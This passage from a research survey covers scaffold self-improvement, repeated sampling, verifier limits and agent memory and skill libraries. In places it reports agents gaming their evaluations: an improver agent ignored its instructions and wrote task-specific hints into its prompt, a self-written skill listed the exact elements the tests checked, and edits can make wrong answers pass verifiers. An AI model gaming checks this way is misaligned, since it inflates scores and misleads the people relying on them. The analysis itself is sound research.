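Gains were smaller for the stronger solver. With GLM-5.2 as the improver, a weak solver that started at 13.9 gained 15.3 points, and a stronger one that started at 38.0 gained 10.4. With Qwen3.7-Max as the improver, the gains were 14.0 and 4.7. In the case with the 4.7-point gain, the solver's search score rose by 20 points while its score on general tasks fell from 73.4 to 46.9, a drop that an improver can miss if it uses only the total score.

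### Deciding which edits to keep

In *What 1,000+ Harness Experiments Taught Me About Self-Improving Agents*, a programmer who posts as megadragon9 describes an agent that worked without strict rules and ignored its instructions. It spent two and a half hours improving a scaffold for Terminal-Bench. It was told not to add hints for particular tasks or change the model's reasoning budget, but it did both. For example, it wrote the date ranges needed for one task into the prompt. megadragon9 then spent about six weeks on the project and tightened the rule for keeping a change. In one stretch the loop rejected 217 candidates because each had failed a task that the existing scaffold solved, though some of those failures were probably noise. This evidence is anecdotal. The early experiments used four or five tasks and the later ones 12 to 14, too few to show how much the scaffold would gain on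 the full benchmark. megadragon9 presents the post as a write-up of the system, "not intended as a benchmark claim".

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, built a similar rule into their system, in which the same model acts as improver and solver. The system groups failed attempts by cause, and the model proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure. It sees failures from one set of tasks only. A second set serves as a regression gate, a check that an edit hasn't broken anything. If $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ are the changes in the number of successes on the first and second set, the system keeps an edit only if

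$$\Delta_{\text{in}} \ge 0,\qquad \Delta_{\text{out}} \ge 0,\qquad \max(\Delta_{\text{in}}, \Delta_{\text{out}}) > 0.$$

An edit that fixes five tasks in one set and breaks one in the other therefore fails. But because the gate uses only each set's total, an edit that breaks one task can still pass if it fixes another in the same set.

The experiment used 64 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the second set, MiniMax M2.5 went from 40.5% to 61.9%, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 23.8% to 38.1%, and GLM-5 from 42.9% to 57.1%. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues call these tasks held-out, but the gate used them to choose edits, so they are not an independent test. The percentages correspond to only 21 tasks with two attempts each, so MiniMax's rise amounts to nine more successes in 42 attempts. Some of the edits may have passed the gate by luck.

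The edits are easy to understand. In one task, MiniMax kept exploring a dataset until time ran out and never wrote the required answer file. An edit added an instruction to create a first version of the output early, and MiniMax finished the task in a later attempt. Qwen had deleted a required script after repeated editing errors, so its new scaffold includes a reminder to check that the required files exist after a tool error. GLM-5 needed a reminder to make environment changes persist across command sessions. Like the repairs in the Darwin Gödel Machine, these edits fix ordinary faults, although the faults differ from model to model.

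The gate has a blind spot, since both sets of tasks come from the same benchmark. An edit that suits only Terminal-Bench can pass. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, tested for this by improving a scaffold on one benchmark and running it unchanged on others. They compared unrestricted editing with a system that limits it in several ways. Their system allows fewer changes per proposal as the run goes on. Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the proposals, also reviews them in a separate step and rejects any that contain task names or answers before they can earn a score. The system also discourages edits that buy a better score with more computation. If an edit raises the score by $\Delta S$, more than chance would explain, its relative increase in tokens $\Delta C$ must satisfy

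$$\Delta C \le \beta_0 + \beta_1 \Delta S,$$

where the two constants set how much extra computation a given gain may cost. In the main comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 improved a scaffold on 120 legal tasks:

| Scaffold | Legal tasks used in the search | Other legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Unrestricted editing | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
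| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

Unrestricted editing did best on the tasks used in the search but gained almost nothing on the other benchmarks. It also gained 2.0 points on new legal tasks, so it hadn't simply memorized individual tasks. The scaffold had become better suited to this kind of legal work, or to the way this benchmark grades it. Meta-Harness showed a similar pattern in a separate comparison, gaining 3.6 points on the search tasks and about one point on the other benchmarks, where two further systems scored below the starting scaffold.

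RRSI's gains were also usually largest on the benchmark used in the search. The largest, 14.1 points, came on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the resulting scaffold added 2.2 points on SWE-bench Verified. The difference may be partly because the model already solved 76.8% of the SWE-bench tasks, which left little room for improvement. RRSI's largest gain on a benchmark outside the search was 4.7 points on JobBench, a test of office and professional work.

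### Better scaffolds or more attempts

Even the RRSI scaffold used 55% more tokens than its starting scaffold, so some of its gain came from extra computation. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether the same computation would help more if the agent tried each task several times. Averaged over three models, an agent with a good starting scaffold solved 68.2% of Terminal-Bench 2.1 tasks with one attempt at each. When it made five attempts and chose among them without seeing any test results, it solved 72.3%. After five rounds of scaffold editing, also without test results, it solved 67.4%.

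Editing worked slightly better with test results. Single attempts with the edited scaffold then succeeded 69.7% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the original in that experiment. But at least one of five attempts with the original scaffold succeeded on 82.0% of tasks, compared with 79.0% for the attempts from the five rounds of editing. Five rounds is a short search, and an improved scaffold can keep helping on new tasks without further search, whereas repeated attempts must be made again for each task. That advantage depends on whether the edits transfer, and Wang and colleagues found only limited benefits on tasks outside the search.

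These experiments support the idea that early edits supply missing tools and repair common faults. The bare agent in Evo-Bench gained a lot from web tools, while agents with well-developed scaffolds gained little from further editing on Terminal-Bench. There is weaker evidence that edits become more specific to the benchmark as a run goes on. Xia, Han and colleagues compared finished scaffolds, so their results don't show when the unhelpful edits were made, and megadragon9's agent was writing hints for particular tasks within its first few hours. Overfitting may depend more on the rules for accepting edits than on how late in a run the edits are made.

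Long games gave a different result. On ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games with unfamiliar rules, Wang and colleagues let the improver adapt the scaffold to each game separately. The agent scored 80% higher than one that used the same budget to refine its play with a fixed scaffold. On the games in another benchmark, EdgeBench, the advantage was 11%. Wang and colleagues point out that the games are hard, work in ways that are new to the model, and give feedback throughout. The agent can therefore keep learning things worth adding to its scaffold, even when the initial scaffold was well built.

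## Repeated sampling and the selection of answers

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, attempting each Terminal-Bench task several times helped an agent more than editing its scaffold did, although the agent probably found right answers to some tasks but submitted wrong ones. Some self-written scaffolds also rely on repeated attempts, including the scaffold of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. The gain from repeated attempts depends on how often the agent produces a right answer and how well it recognizes one.

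### Coverage

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If $p$ is 0.01, 100 attempts include a right answer 63% of the time, and 1,000 attempts almost always do. If $p$ is 0, no number of attempts is enough. A language model rarely gives any text a probability of exactly zero, so unlimited sampling would in theory solve everything, as Brown, Juravsky and colleagues point out in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). But a chance of one in a billion is too small to help in practice, and any ceiling that researchers measure this way depends on how many attempts they ran.

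Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of a benchmark's tasks for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Putting the average single-attempt success rate $p$ into the formula $1 - (1 - p)^k$ can greatly overestimate it. Suppose one task has $p = 0.54$ and another has $p = 0$. The average is 0.27, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts, but actual coverage is 50% because no attempt solves the second task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a real case with the same average. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, 27% of the time on average, but its coverage after ten attempts is only 61% because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

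Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so researchers make $n$ attempts at a task and count the $c$ correct ones. Using $c/n$ in place of $p$ gives an estimate that is too low on average. The standard estimator instead asks how often $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$, without replacement, would all be wrong:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

With two correct attempts out of ten and $k = 5$, 56 of the 252 possible draws contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 78%. The shortcut would give 67%. If fewer than $k$ attempts are wrong, every draw contains a correct attempt and the estimate is 100%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over all tasks. A single value of $k$ can mislead, since training can move pass@1 and coverage at high $k$ in opposite directions, according to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026).

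### Ten thousand attempts per problem

Brown and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from 2024 models. On CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. For many of the models, each tenfold increase in attempts added a similar number of percentage points over a wide range. Such a curve appears to plateau early when the number of attempts is plotted on a linear scale, although the share of problems solved is still rising.

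None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because they had seen too little code in training. On MATH, however, the tiny Pythia-160M's score rose from 0.27% to 57%. Only the final answer counts on MATH, so some of that rise may be lucky guessing. Brown and colleagues read 105 worked solutions that reached correct answers to easier school problems and found over 90% of them sound, but those solutions came from the much stronger Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

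These numbers are achievable only if something can pick out the right answer. On MATH, Brown and colleagues tried majority voting, which submits the most common answer, and a reward model trained to score answers. As the number of attempts increased from 100 to 10,000, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the best accuracy with voting or the reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

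The 56% on SWE-bench Lite includes every issue for which at least one of the 250 repairs passed the benchmark's hidden tests. An agent working on a new bug doesn't have those tests to help it choose a repair. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests could also give different results for the same repair, so making many attempts raised the chance that one would pass by luck.

Current models show the same gap. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi et al., 2026) reports that going from one attempt to five on Terminal-Bench 4 adds 13.0 points of coverage for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming et al., 2026) tested agents on search, coding, reasoning and tool use. Four attempts instead of one raised coverage by about half on average, but every method of choosing an answer lagged behind, and some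 did worse as the number of attempts grew. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), going from 8 attempts to 16 raised coverage on a hard set of problems from 60.32% to 68.93%, while the accuracy of the selected answers went from 37.87% to 37.99%.

Even a large and varied pool of agents leaves some tasks unsolved. Iyengar examined 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified and found 26 of its 500 issues that none of them had solved. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark suggests that some of those issues may have faulty tests that reject correct repairs.

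### Wrong answers that pass the check

Suppose an agent keeps trying until a verifier accepts an answer, and then submits that answer. The verifier accepts every right answer, but it also accepts wrong ones at a rate $f$. Each attempt is then right with probability $p$, wrong but accepted with probability $(1-p)f$, and rejected with probability $(1-p)(1-f)$. A rejection just leads to another attempt with the same odds. The first accepted answer is therefore right with probability

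$$p\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\big[(1-p)(1-f)\big]^j=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-f)}=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The result does not depend on the number of attempts, so spending more computation on sampling does not improve it. With $p = 0.1$ and $f = 0.05$, it is 69%. With $p = 0.01$ and the same verifier, it is only 17%, because there are 99 wrong answers for every right one and the verifier accepts about five of them. To reach 90% on this harder task, the verifier could accept only about one wrong answer in 900.

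Iyengar also derives the result for a limited number of attempts $N$. If $s = p+(1-p)f$ is the chance that the verifier accepts any given attempt, the agent submits a right answer with probability

$$\frac{p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

For $p = 0.1$ and $f = 0.05$, this gives:

| Attempts allowed | Coverage | Right answer submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | 65% | 55% |
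| 20 | 88% | 66% |
| 50 | 99% | 69% |

In the first few attempts, the faulty verifier does almost as well as a perfect one. The difference appears only with more attempts, so a short experiment can make a verifier look better than it is.

Rejecting right answers also does harm. If the verifier in the example also rejected half of all right answers, the limit would fall from 69% to 53%. With $f = 0$, such rejections would only require more attempts. But an agent with a single attempt cannot try again after a right answer is rejected. In one of Iyengar's comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, a model that judged repairs and rejected the doubtful ones lowered the success rate of single attempts from 32.5% to 25.1%.

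Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false acceptances using short programming problems with two sets of tests. They used the ordinary tests as the verifier and a much more thorough set to determine which solutions were correct. One problem asks for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A solution that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the ordinary tests, which contained only whole numbers. Errors like this were common enough among the weaker models' accepted solutions that several of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts.

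Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for submitting a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the reward for a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if attempts were free. Later attempts are riskier because the agent has already finished the easy tasks, and those that remain have a low $p$, so an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

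A stronger model's mistakes can be harder for a verifier to catch. Using the samples that Stroebl and colleagues released, Iyengar calculated that the ordinary tests passed 1.5% of the wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weak models' accepted solutions are less reliable, because weak models make far more mistakes. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then by the formula 88% of the weak model's accepted solutions would be right, compared with 97% of the strong model's. Iyengar concludes that one has to remeasure a verifier whenever the model producing the answers changes. The same may be true after a big change to the scaffold, because the agent's remaining mistakes could be of a different kind.

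### Voting and shared mistakes

Majority voting needs no verifier, but it helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time, a vote among three independent attempts is right 64.8% of the time, and a larger vote is right more often. If the model is right only 40% of the time, a vote among three lowers that to 35.2%. On open-ended questions, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. An answer that appears in 30% of attempts wins if each wrong answer appears in 10%, but loses if one wrong answer appears in 40%. Once there are enough attempts to show which answer is most common, more attempts don't change the result. This is why voting on MATH leveled off, even as rare right answers kept adding to coverage.

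Voting also works much less well when the attempts fail on the same tasks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured this by giving the same 55 bug reports to 30 "workers", which were five runs of each of six setups. Each setup combined Claude Sonnet or Claude Haiku with one of three kinds of feedback. On 23 of the reports, at least half of the workers failed, so a majority vote would have failed too, counting ties as failures. On at least one report, all 30 failed. The count of 23 is the same whether a repair has to pass 60% of the tests or all of them.

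Considered alone, the 15 Sonnet workers were far from independent and mostly failed on the same repairs. On average, each failed 14.7% of the tasks. If these failures had been independent and equally likely on every task, a majority of the workers would have failed about one task in 2,000. A majority actually failed 8 of the 55, or 14.5%, so a vote would have done no better than a typical single run.

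Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues point out that this pool had very little diversity, since both models came from one company and the feedback made no detectable difference. They leave open whether models from different companies would make more varied mistakes. Iyengar's data on older models suggest that mixing helps, but only modestly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, yet their solve rates on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80. Dividing the attempts between them added 1.6 points of coverage, whereas it would have added 5 if their failures had been independent.

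Judges share mistakes as well. Of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 problems, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight language models that Iyengar used as judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one therefore made almost no difference on that benchmark. On GPQA's science questions, the judges disagreed more usefully, and nine judgments added as much as 4.8 points. More judges help if most of them reject the typical wrong answer, which has to be measured for each kind of task.

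### Models as judges of their own attempts

An agent without tests can also ask its own model to score the attempts. Buvanesh and colleagues studied why this stops helping. Take one right and one wrong answer to the same problem, and let $q$ be the chance that the model scores the wrong one at least as high as the right one. They split this error into two parts:

$$q = q^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first part is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Averaging over repeated judgments reduces the variance, which pushes $q$ toward 0 or 1. Averaging will usually correct the mistake if the model prefers the wrong answer one time in five, but if it does so four times in five, averaging will usually make it choose wrongly nearly every time.

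In their experiments, two small open models each chose among 128 of their own attempts at mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. More judging made the rankings more consistent, but the bias stopped falling, and the accuracy of the selected answers leveled off 14.3 points below coverage on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's selections on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with eight attempts per task, also leveled off about 9 points below coverage.

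Some of that gap comes from how the scaffold organizes the judging. Buvanesh and colleagues had the model score random groups of four answers together, several times. On the mathematics and puzzle problems, the best accuracy this achieved was 2 to 7 points higher than that of the strongest earlier method. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports further gains from finer scores, repeated evaluation and splitting the judgment into separate criteria. An improver could make all of these changes without altering the model's weights.

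Using a different model as the judge can make a bigger difference, though the evidence is mixed. In *SWE-World* (2026), a coding agent scored 55.0% on SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. When verifier models chose among eight attempts, two existing verifiers raised the score to 59.4% and 59.6%, and a third, which predicts a test report for each repair before judging it, raised it to 68.2%. The attempts came from the same agent, so the third verifier's lead of about nine points came entirely from better selection. In a preliminary experiment, Buvanesh and colleagues found that other models' judgments could reduce the bias of a small model's rankings. But when Li and colleagues used GPT-5 as an outside judge, it generally did worse than the models judging their own attempts. They suspect that a model can more easily follow its own way of working.

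Another option is to have the model combine several attempts into new ones, round after round. Selection still matters because bad attempts can spread. Buvanesh and colleagues tested such a method on coding problems and found that final accuracy was 6 points lower with 128 candidates per round than with 8, despite using about 16 times as much computation. On one problem, the model had to write a complete program without calling any tools, but 5.8% of its initial answers contained tool calls. The model copied these into later rounds until 40% of its answers contained them. Dropping the lower-scoring half of the candidates after each round nearly eliminated the tool calls and raised accuracy on that problem from 40% to 87%.

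### Which limit matters where

In formal mathematics, a proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so $f$ is practically zero. If the formal statement matches the intended claim, the first accepted proof is as good as any other, and coverage limits the success rate. More attempts keep helping as long as $p$ is above zero. Search guided by exact scores, as in FunSearch, has the same advantage. Scaffold changes can then matter a great deal. An edit that raises $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 increases coverage about as much as making ten times as many attempts, and a new tool may let the agent solve a task it couldn't solve before.

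When answers can't be checked reliably, selecting a right answer is usually harder than generating one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced a right answer to nearly every MATH problem but still submitted a wrong one more than half the time. More attempts would hardly have changed that. An improver working on such questions would do better to look for ways to check answers, such as running a calculation in code or comparing a claim with a source. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that, for agents that make a second attempt at long tasks, the remaining room for improvement is in choosing between the attempts.

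Software is in between. An agent can run a project's existing tests, but tests for the bug it is fixing often don't exist yet, so it has to write its own or judge the fix by reading it. Both limits apply here. On Terminal-Bench, agents lose about ten points by choosing the wrong attempt, and SWE-bench Verified includes issues that none of 175 systems has solved.

A faulty verifier does more damage when an improver uses it to decide which scaffold edits to keep. The improver then favors any edit that gets more answers accepted, even if the verifier has missed errors in those answers. The agent's score can therefore rise while its ability stays the same or falls. Model judges can be easy to exploit. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) reports that some reward an answer merely for containing certain trigger tokens. Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained against imperfect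 verifiers may also learn to exploit them.

Consider again an agent with $p = 0.1$ and a verifier with $f = 0.05$, with 20 attempts allowed per task. The verifier accepts an answer on 96% of tasks, and the accepted answer is right on 66% of all tasks. Suppose an edit leaves $p$ unchanged but makes the agent's wrong answers more convincing, so that half of them pass. The verifier then accepts an answer on nearly every task, but the accepted answer is right on only 18% of them. An improver that measures only how often the verifier accepts an answer would keep this edit.

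## Memory, reflection and skill libraries

An agent can write down what went wrong in one attempt at a task and read the note before trying again. Without such notes, independent attempts all start with the same knowledge. If the agent keeps the note for later tasks, it has changed its scaffold, and the note can help with those tasks too. Agents have stored written advice, working programs and folders of instructions in this way. A faulty verifier does harm here too, because an agent that mistakes a failure for a success will write down the wrong lesson.

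### Notes after a failed attempt

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an early, simple version. The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator (a set of tests, a fixed rule or another call to a model) decides whether it failed. After a failure, the model reads the log, writes a few sentences about what to do differently, and starts the task again with those sentences in its prompt. In one task from ALFWorld, a collection of household chores in a text-based game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug first and then failed to use the lamp. It wrote a note to find the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded.

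The agent stores only its last one to three notes and reads all of them, so it has nothing to search. The notes concern only the task it is retrying, so it learns across attempts at one task rather than across tasks. With GPT-3, the agent solved 130 of the 134 ALFWorld tasks within 12 trials. The number solved rose most between the first two trials, then climbed slowly and steadily. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials.

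On WebShop, where the agent has to find and buy products in an online store, Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment after four trials because the agent's notes weren't helping. The agent needed to try very different searches, but it didn't come up with any in its notes.

### A library of programs

An agent can also store code. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie et al., 2023) has GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs that control a character. The model proposes a goal, such as crafting a stone shovel, that suits what the character already has, and writes a program for it. The game runs the program and returns errors and messages, for example that the character needs two more planks. The model gets up to four rounds to fix the program. If a second copy of GPT-4 judges that the character has reached the goal, Voyager adds the program to a library.

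The library indexes each program by an embedding of its description, which is a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a new goal, the agent drafts a rough plan, embeds the plan together with feedback from the game, and retrieves the five programs whose descriptions have the closest embeddings. It can then build a new program out of old ones.

Wang and colleagues counted how many different items the agent discovered, and how many rounds of prompting it needed to make its first tool of each material. It found 63 items in 160 rounds. Without the library, discoveries tended to level off late in the run. The tools show where the library helped:

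| First tool made of | Rounds with library | Rounds without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 | 7 |
| Stone | 11 | 9 |
| Iron | 21 | 29 |
| Diamond | 102 (one run of three) | not reached in 160 |

The library made no real difference for the first two tools, but it seems to have mattered more for later goals that depended on earlier ones. This is consistent with compounding, but the evidence is thin because the difference for iron tools is within the variation across three runs, and only one run reached diamond. A second test, in a new world with an empty inventory, is more convincing. The agent made a diamond pickaxe in all three attempts with the library, after an average of 19 rounds, and in two of three without it, after an average of 36.

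Minecraft suits skill libraries unusually well, since its recipes build on one another and a program that worked once will usually work again. The library also did not make up for a weaker model. The agent discovered 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did.

### A playbook that grows item by item

Written advice is harder to maintain than code, because nothing crashes when a model edits it badly. An earlier method, Dynamic Cheatsheet, had the model rewrite all its notes after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the Darwin Gödel Machine's) reports a failure of this approach on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated apps such as email by writing code. After 60 steps, the notes ran to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed the notes to 122 tokens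 and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without notes.

The ACE system keeps a playbook of short items, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled, and never lets the model rewrite the whole text. The agent attempts a task and marks the items that were useful or harmful. A second call to the model draws lessons from the attempt, and a third turns the lessons into a few new or changed items. Ordinary code then merges these into the list and removes near-duplicates. The playbook goes into the prompt, and the model has to pick out what applies. This makes prompts long, but in a test with GPT-5.1 the provider's cache supplied 91.8% of the input tokens, which cut the cost of input by 82.6%.

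Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 for all three roles, so the lessons did not come from a stronger model. After practice on separate training tasks, ACE raised the average success rate across two sets of AppWorld test tasks and two scoring methods from 42.4% to 59.4%. GEPA, which rewrites prompts, reached 46.4%. A single pass over the training tasks accounted for 14.4 of the 17 percentage points ACE gained, and repeated passes added only 2.6. The gains flattened quickly, but repeating the same tasks is a poor guide to how much new tasks would have added.

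The best length for a playbook seems to depend on the task. Zhang and colleagues concede that questions like those in HotpotQA, where GEPA did well, often need only brief instructions. A later system, described in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026), adjusts the length from 1,500 tokens for some tasks to 86,000 for others. It also reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer runs.

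### Lessons from a stream of tasks

ACE's main AppWorld result came from practice before the test, whereas in *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tasks arrive one at a time and nobody tells the agent whether it solved them. After each task, the model judges its own attempt and writes up to three lessons, which are strategies if it thinks it succeeded and warnings if it thinks it failed. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short explanation. For a new task, the agent uses embeddings to find the most similar earlier task and adds that task's lessons to the prompt. The system never merges or deletes lessons.

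One task in WebArena, a collection of tasks on realistic websites, asks for the date of a customer's first purchase. The agent without memory looked at a table of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. When it had memory, it found an earlier lesson about checking the full history and answered correctly. Over the experiment's 684 tasks, memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, the two Gemini models gained 4.6 and 3.4 points. Total token use, including judging and note-writing, rose by only about 4% with Flash on WebArena, so extra computation can't explain much of the gain.

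The agent did better with lessons from one earlier task than with lessons from several. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory and 49.7% with lessons from one task, but 46.0%, 45.5% and 44.4% with lessons from two, three and four tasks. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the extra lessons add noise or contradict one another. A larger store is more likely to contain a close match, but the agent benefits only if the search ranks that match first.

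Memory also made repeated sampling more effective. With five attempts at each shopping task, coverage was 62.1% with memory and 52.4% without. When the model had to choose one of its own attempts, it scored 55.1% with memory and 42.2% without. The system also wrote better lessons by comparing the five attempts.

The lessons helped less on new kinds of websites. On Mind2Web, another web benchmark, memory raised the share of correct steps on such sites from 31.9% to 36.6% with Flash, but the agent completed only 1.6% of these tasks without an error, up from 1.0%.

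### Learning without outside feedback

These methods all depend on the agent finding out how well it did. Shinn and colleagues tested this in 2023 by removing parts of Reflexion on 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them in one attempt. When it wrote its own tests, ran them and reflected on the failures, it solved 68%. When it reflected without running tests, it solved only 52%, because it couldn't tell when a program was already right and broke some working ones by continuing to edit them. When it ran tests but didn't write reflections, it still solved 60%.

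Tests that the model writes itself can also mislead. On MBPP, a set of easy Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On HumanEval, a similar set, only 1.4% of the passing programs were wrong, and Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 91.0%.

ACE had the same weakness two years later. In AppWorld, the agent gets feedback because its code either runs or fails, and practice without the correct answers worked nearly as well as practice with them (57.2% against 59.4%). When the agent labels terms in financial reports, no error message tells it that a label is wrong. Its score on that task fell from 70.7% to 67.3% when it updated its playbook during the test without seeing the answers, but rose to 76.7% when it saw them. Yet on financial calculations it improved from 67.5% to 78.5% without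 the answers, so a playbook can still help when feedback is missing.

ReasoningBank worked with a mediocre judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged its own attempts at shopping tasks correctly 72.7% of the time, and simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90% led to similar success rates. A lesson from a misjudged attempt may still be useful, and a useless one does harm only if a later task retrieves it. Wrong judgments are more harmful in self-correction, because they can spoil the answer itself. Judging is still a problem for newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had trouble choosing among its own Terminal-Bench attempts.

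### Skills written by people and by models

Many current agents load skills, Anthropic's term for folders of written instructions that sometimes include scripts, templates or reference documents. The agent sees a skill's name and one-line description, and opens the rest if it looks relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of skills on 87 tasks from fields such as finance, science and office work, using tests to grade the results. It ran 18 combinations of model and scaffold with and without skills that people had prepared.

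The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. One task was to use US streamflow data to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Agents without the skill improvised statistics and succeeded 1.9% of the time. The skill named the standard US method for estimating flood frequency and gave the function calls for it, and success rose to 68.5%. Gains were smaller in software engineering (11.6 points) and mathematics (9.7 points), where models probably know the procedures already. The average is optimistic because the benchmark's reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference and took skills only from the top quarter for quality.

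Li and colleagues then had three agents write their own skills:

| Agent and model | No skills | Own skills | Skills from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The often repeated finding that self-written skills bring no benefit on average comes from an earlier version of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026) reports that they lowered the score on that version by 1.3 points across seven combinations of agent and model. The current results show losses of 8 to 12 points. These larger losses don't show that newer models write worse skills, because the agents and the tasks both changed. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) compared the 87 current tasks with an earlier set of 86 and found only 79 in common, some of them altered.

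The experiment did not test whether a model can write good skills from experience. A model read the task and looked around the environment, but it was told to write a reusable skill and not to solve the task. A fresh session then attempted the task with that skill. The model therefore wrote the skill before it had succeeded or failed at the task, whereas in Reflexion, Voyager, ACE and ReasoningBank the writing comes after an attempt. The experiment suggests that a model gains nothing by writing out in advance what it already believes.

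Even the losses are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues read a sample of the logs and found that in ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the skill. A skill the agent hadn't opened couldn't have misled it, so the drop of more than 11 points for both agents remains largely unexplained. Missing runs could account for at most three points. Claude Code wrote the skill and solved the task in the same workspace, and in one run it ran out of time writing the skill before it had submitted anything. The clearest success was a kind of cheating, because the model had listed the exact page elements that the tests would check.

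Some self-written skills were wrong or careless. For a task on measuring vital signs by radar, the model wrote a script whose plausibility limits were too loose to catch its own implausible output. The human-written skill for this task included a cross-check. Another self-written skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimeters, and the agent followed it without question and calculated a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. This example is weaker evidence of a bad skill, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept millimeters too.

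Skills from people sometimes hurt too, lowering the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks, often by prescribing a heavy procedure where a simple one would have worked. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10.1. The five tasks with the longest instructions gained only 0.7. That last result seems to conflict with ACE, which argues that models do better with long, detailed notes. But ACE's notes all concern one environment and include a record of which ones helped, and five tasks are too few to settle the question.

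SkillsBench also makes the right skill easy to find, because each task comes with its own small set. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tests agents under conditions closer to ordinary use. Performance dropped substantially as agents went from being told to load the right skills, to deciding for themselves, to deciding with irrelevant skills mixed in from a collection of 34,000. Weak models sometimes load no skill at all.

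### New facts in a fixed model

Stored text can give a fixed model facts that its weights lack, such as the rules of a company's internal software or anything that happened after training. In SkillsBench, no agent managed to analyze a set of hedge fund filings without help, but 68.5% of attempts succeeded with a skill that described the regulator's data service and the format of the filings. People wrote that skill, but an agent can also discover such facts itself, as ACE did with AppWorld's apps. A skill can also help without adding facts. Large models have very likely read about the standard flood method in training, so the flood skill may have worked mainly by pointing them to it.

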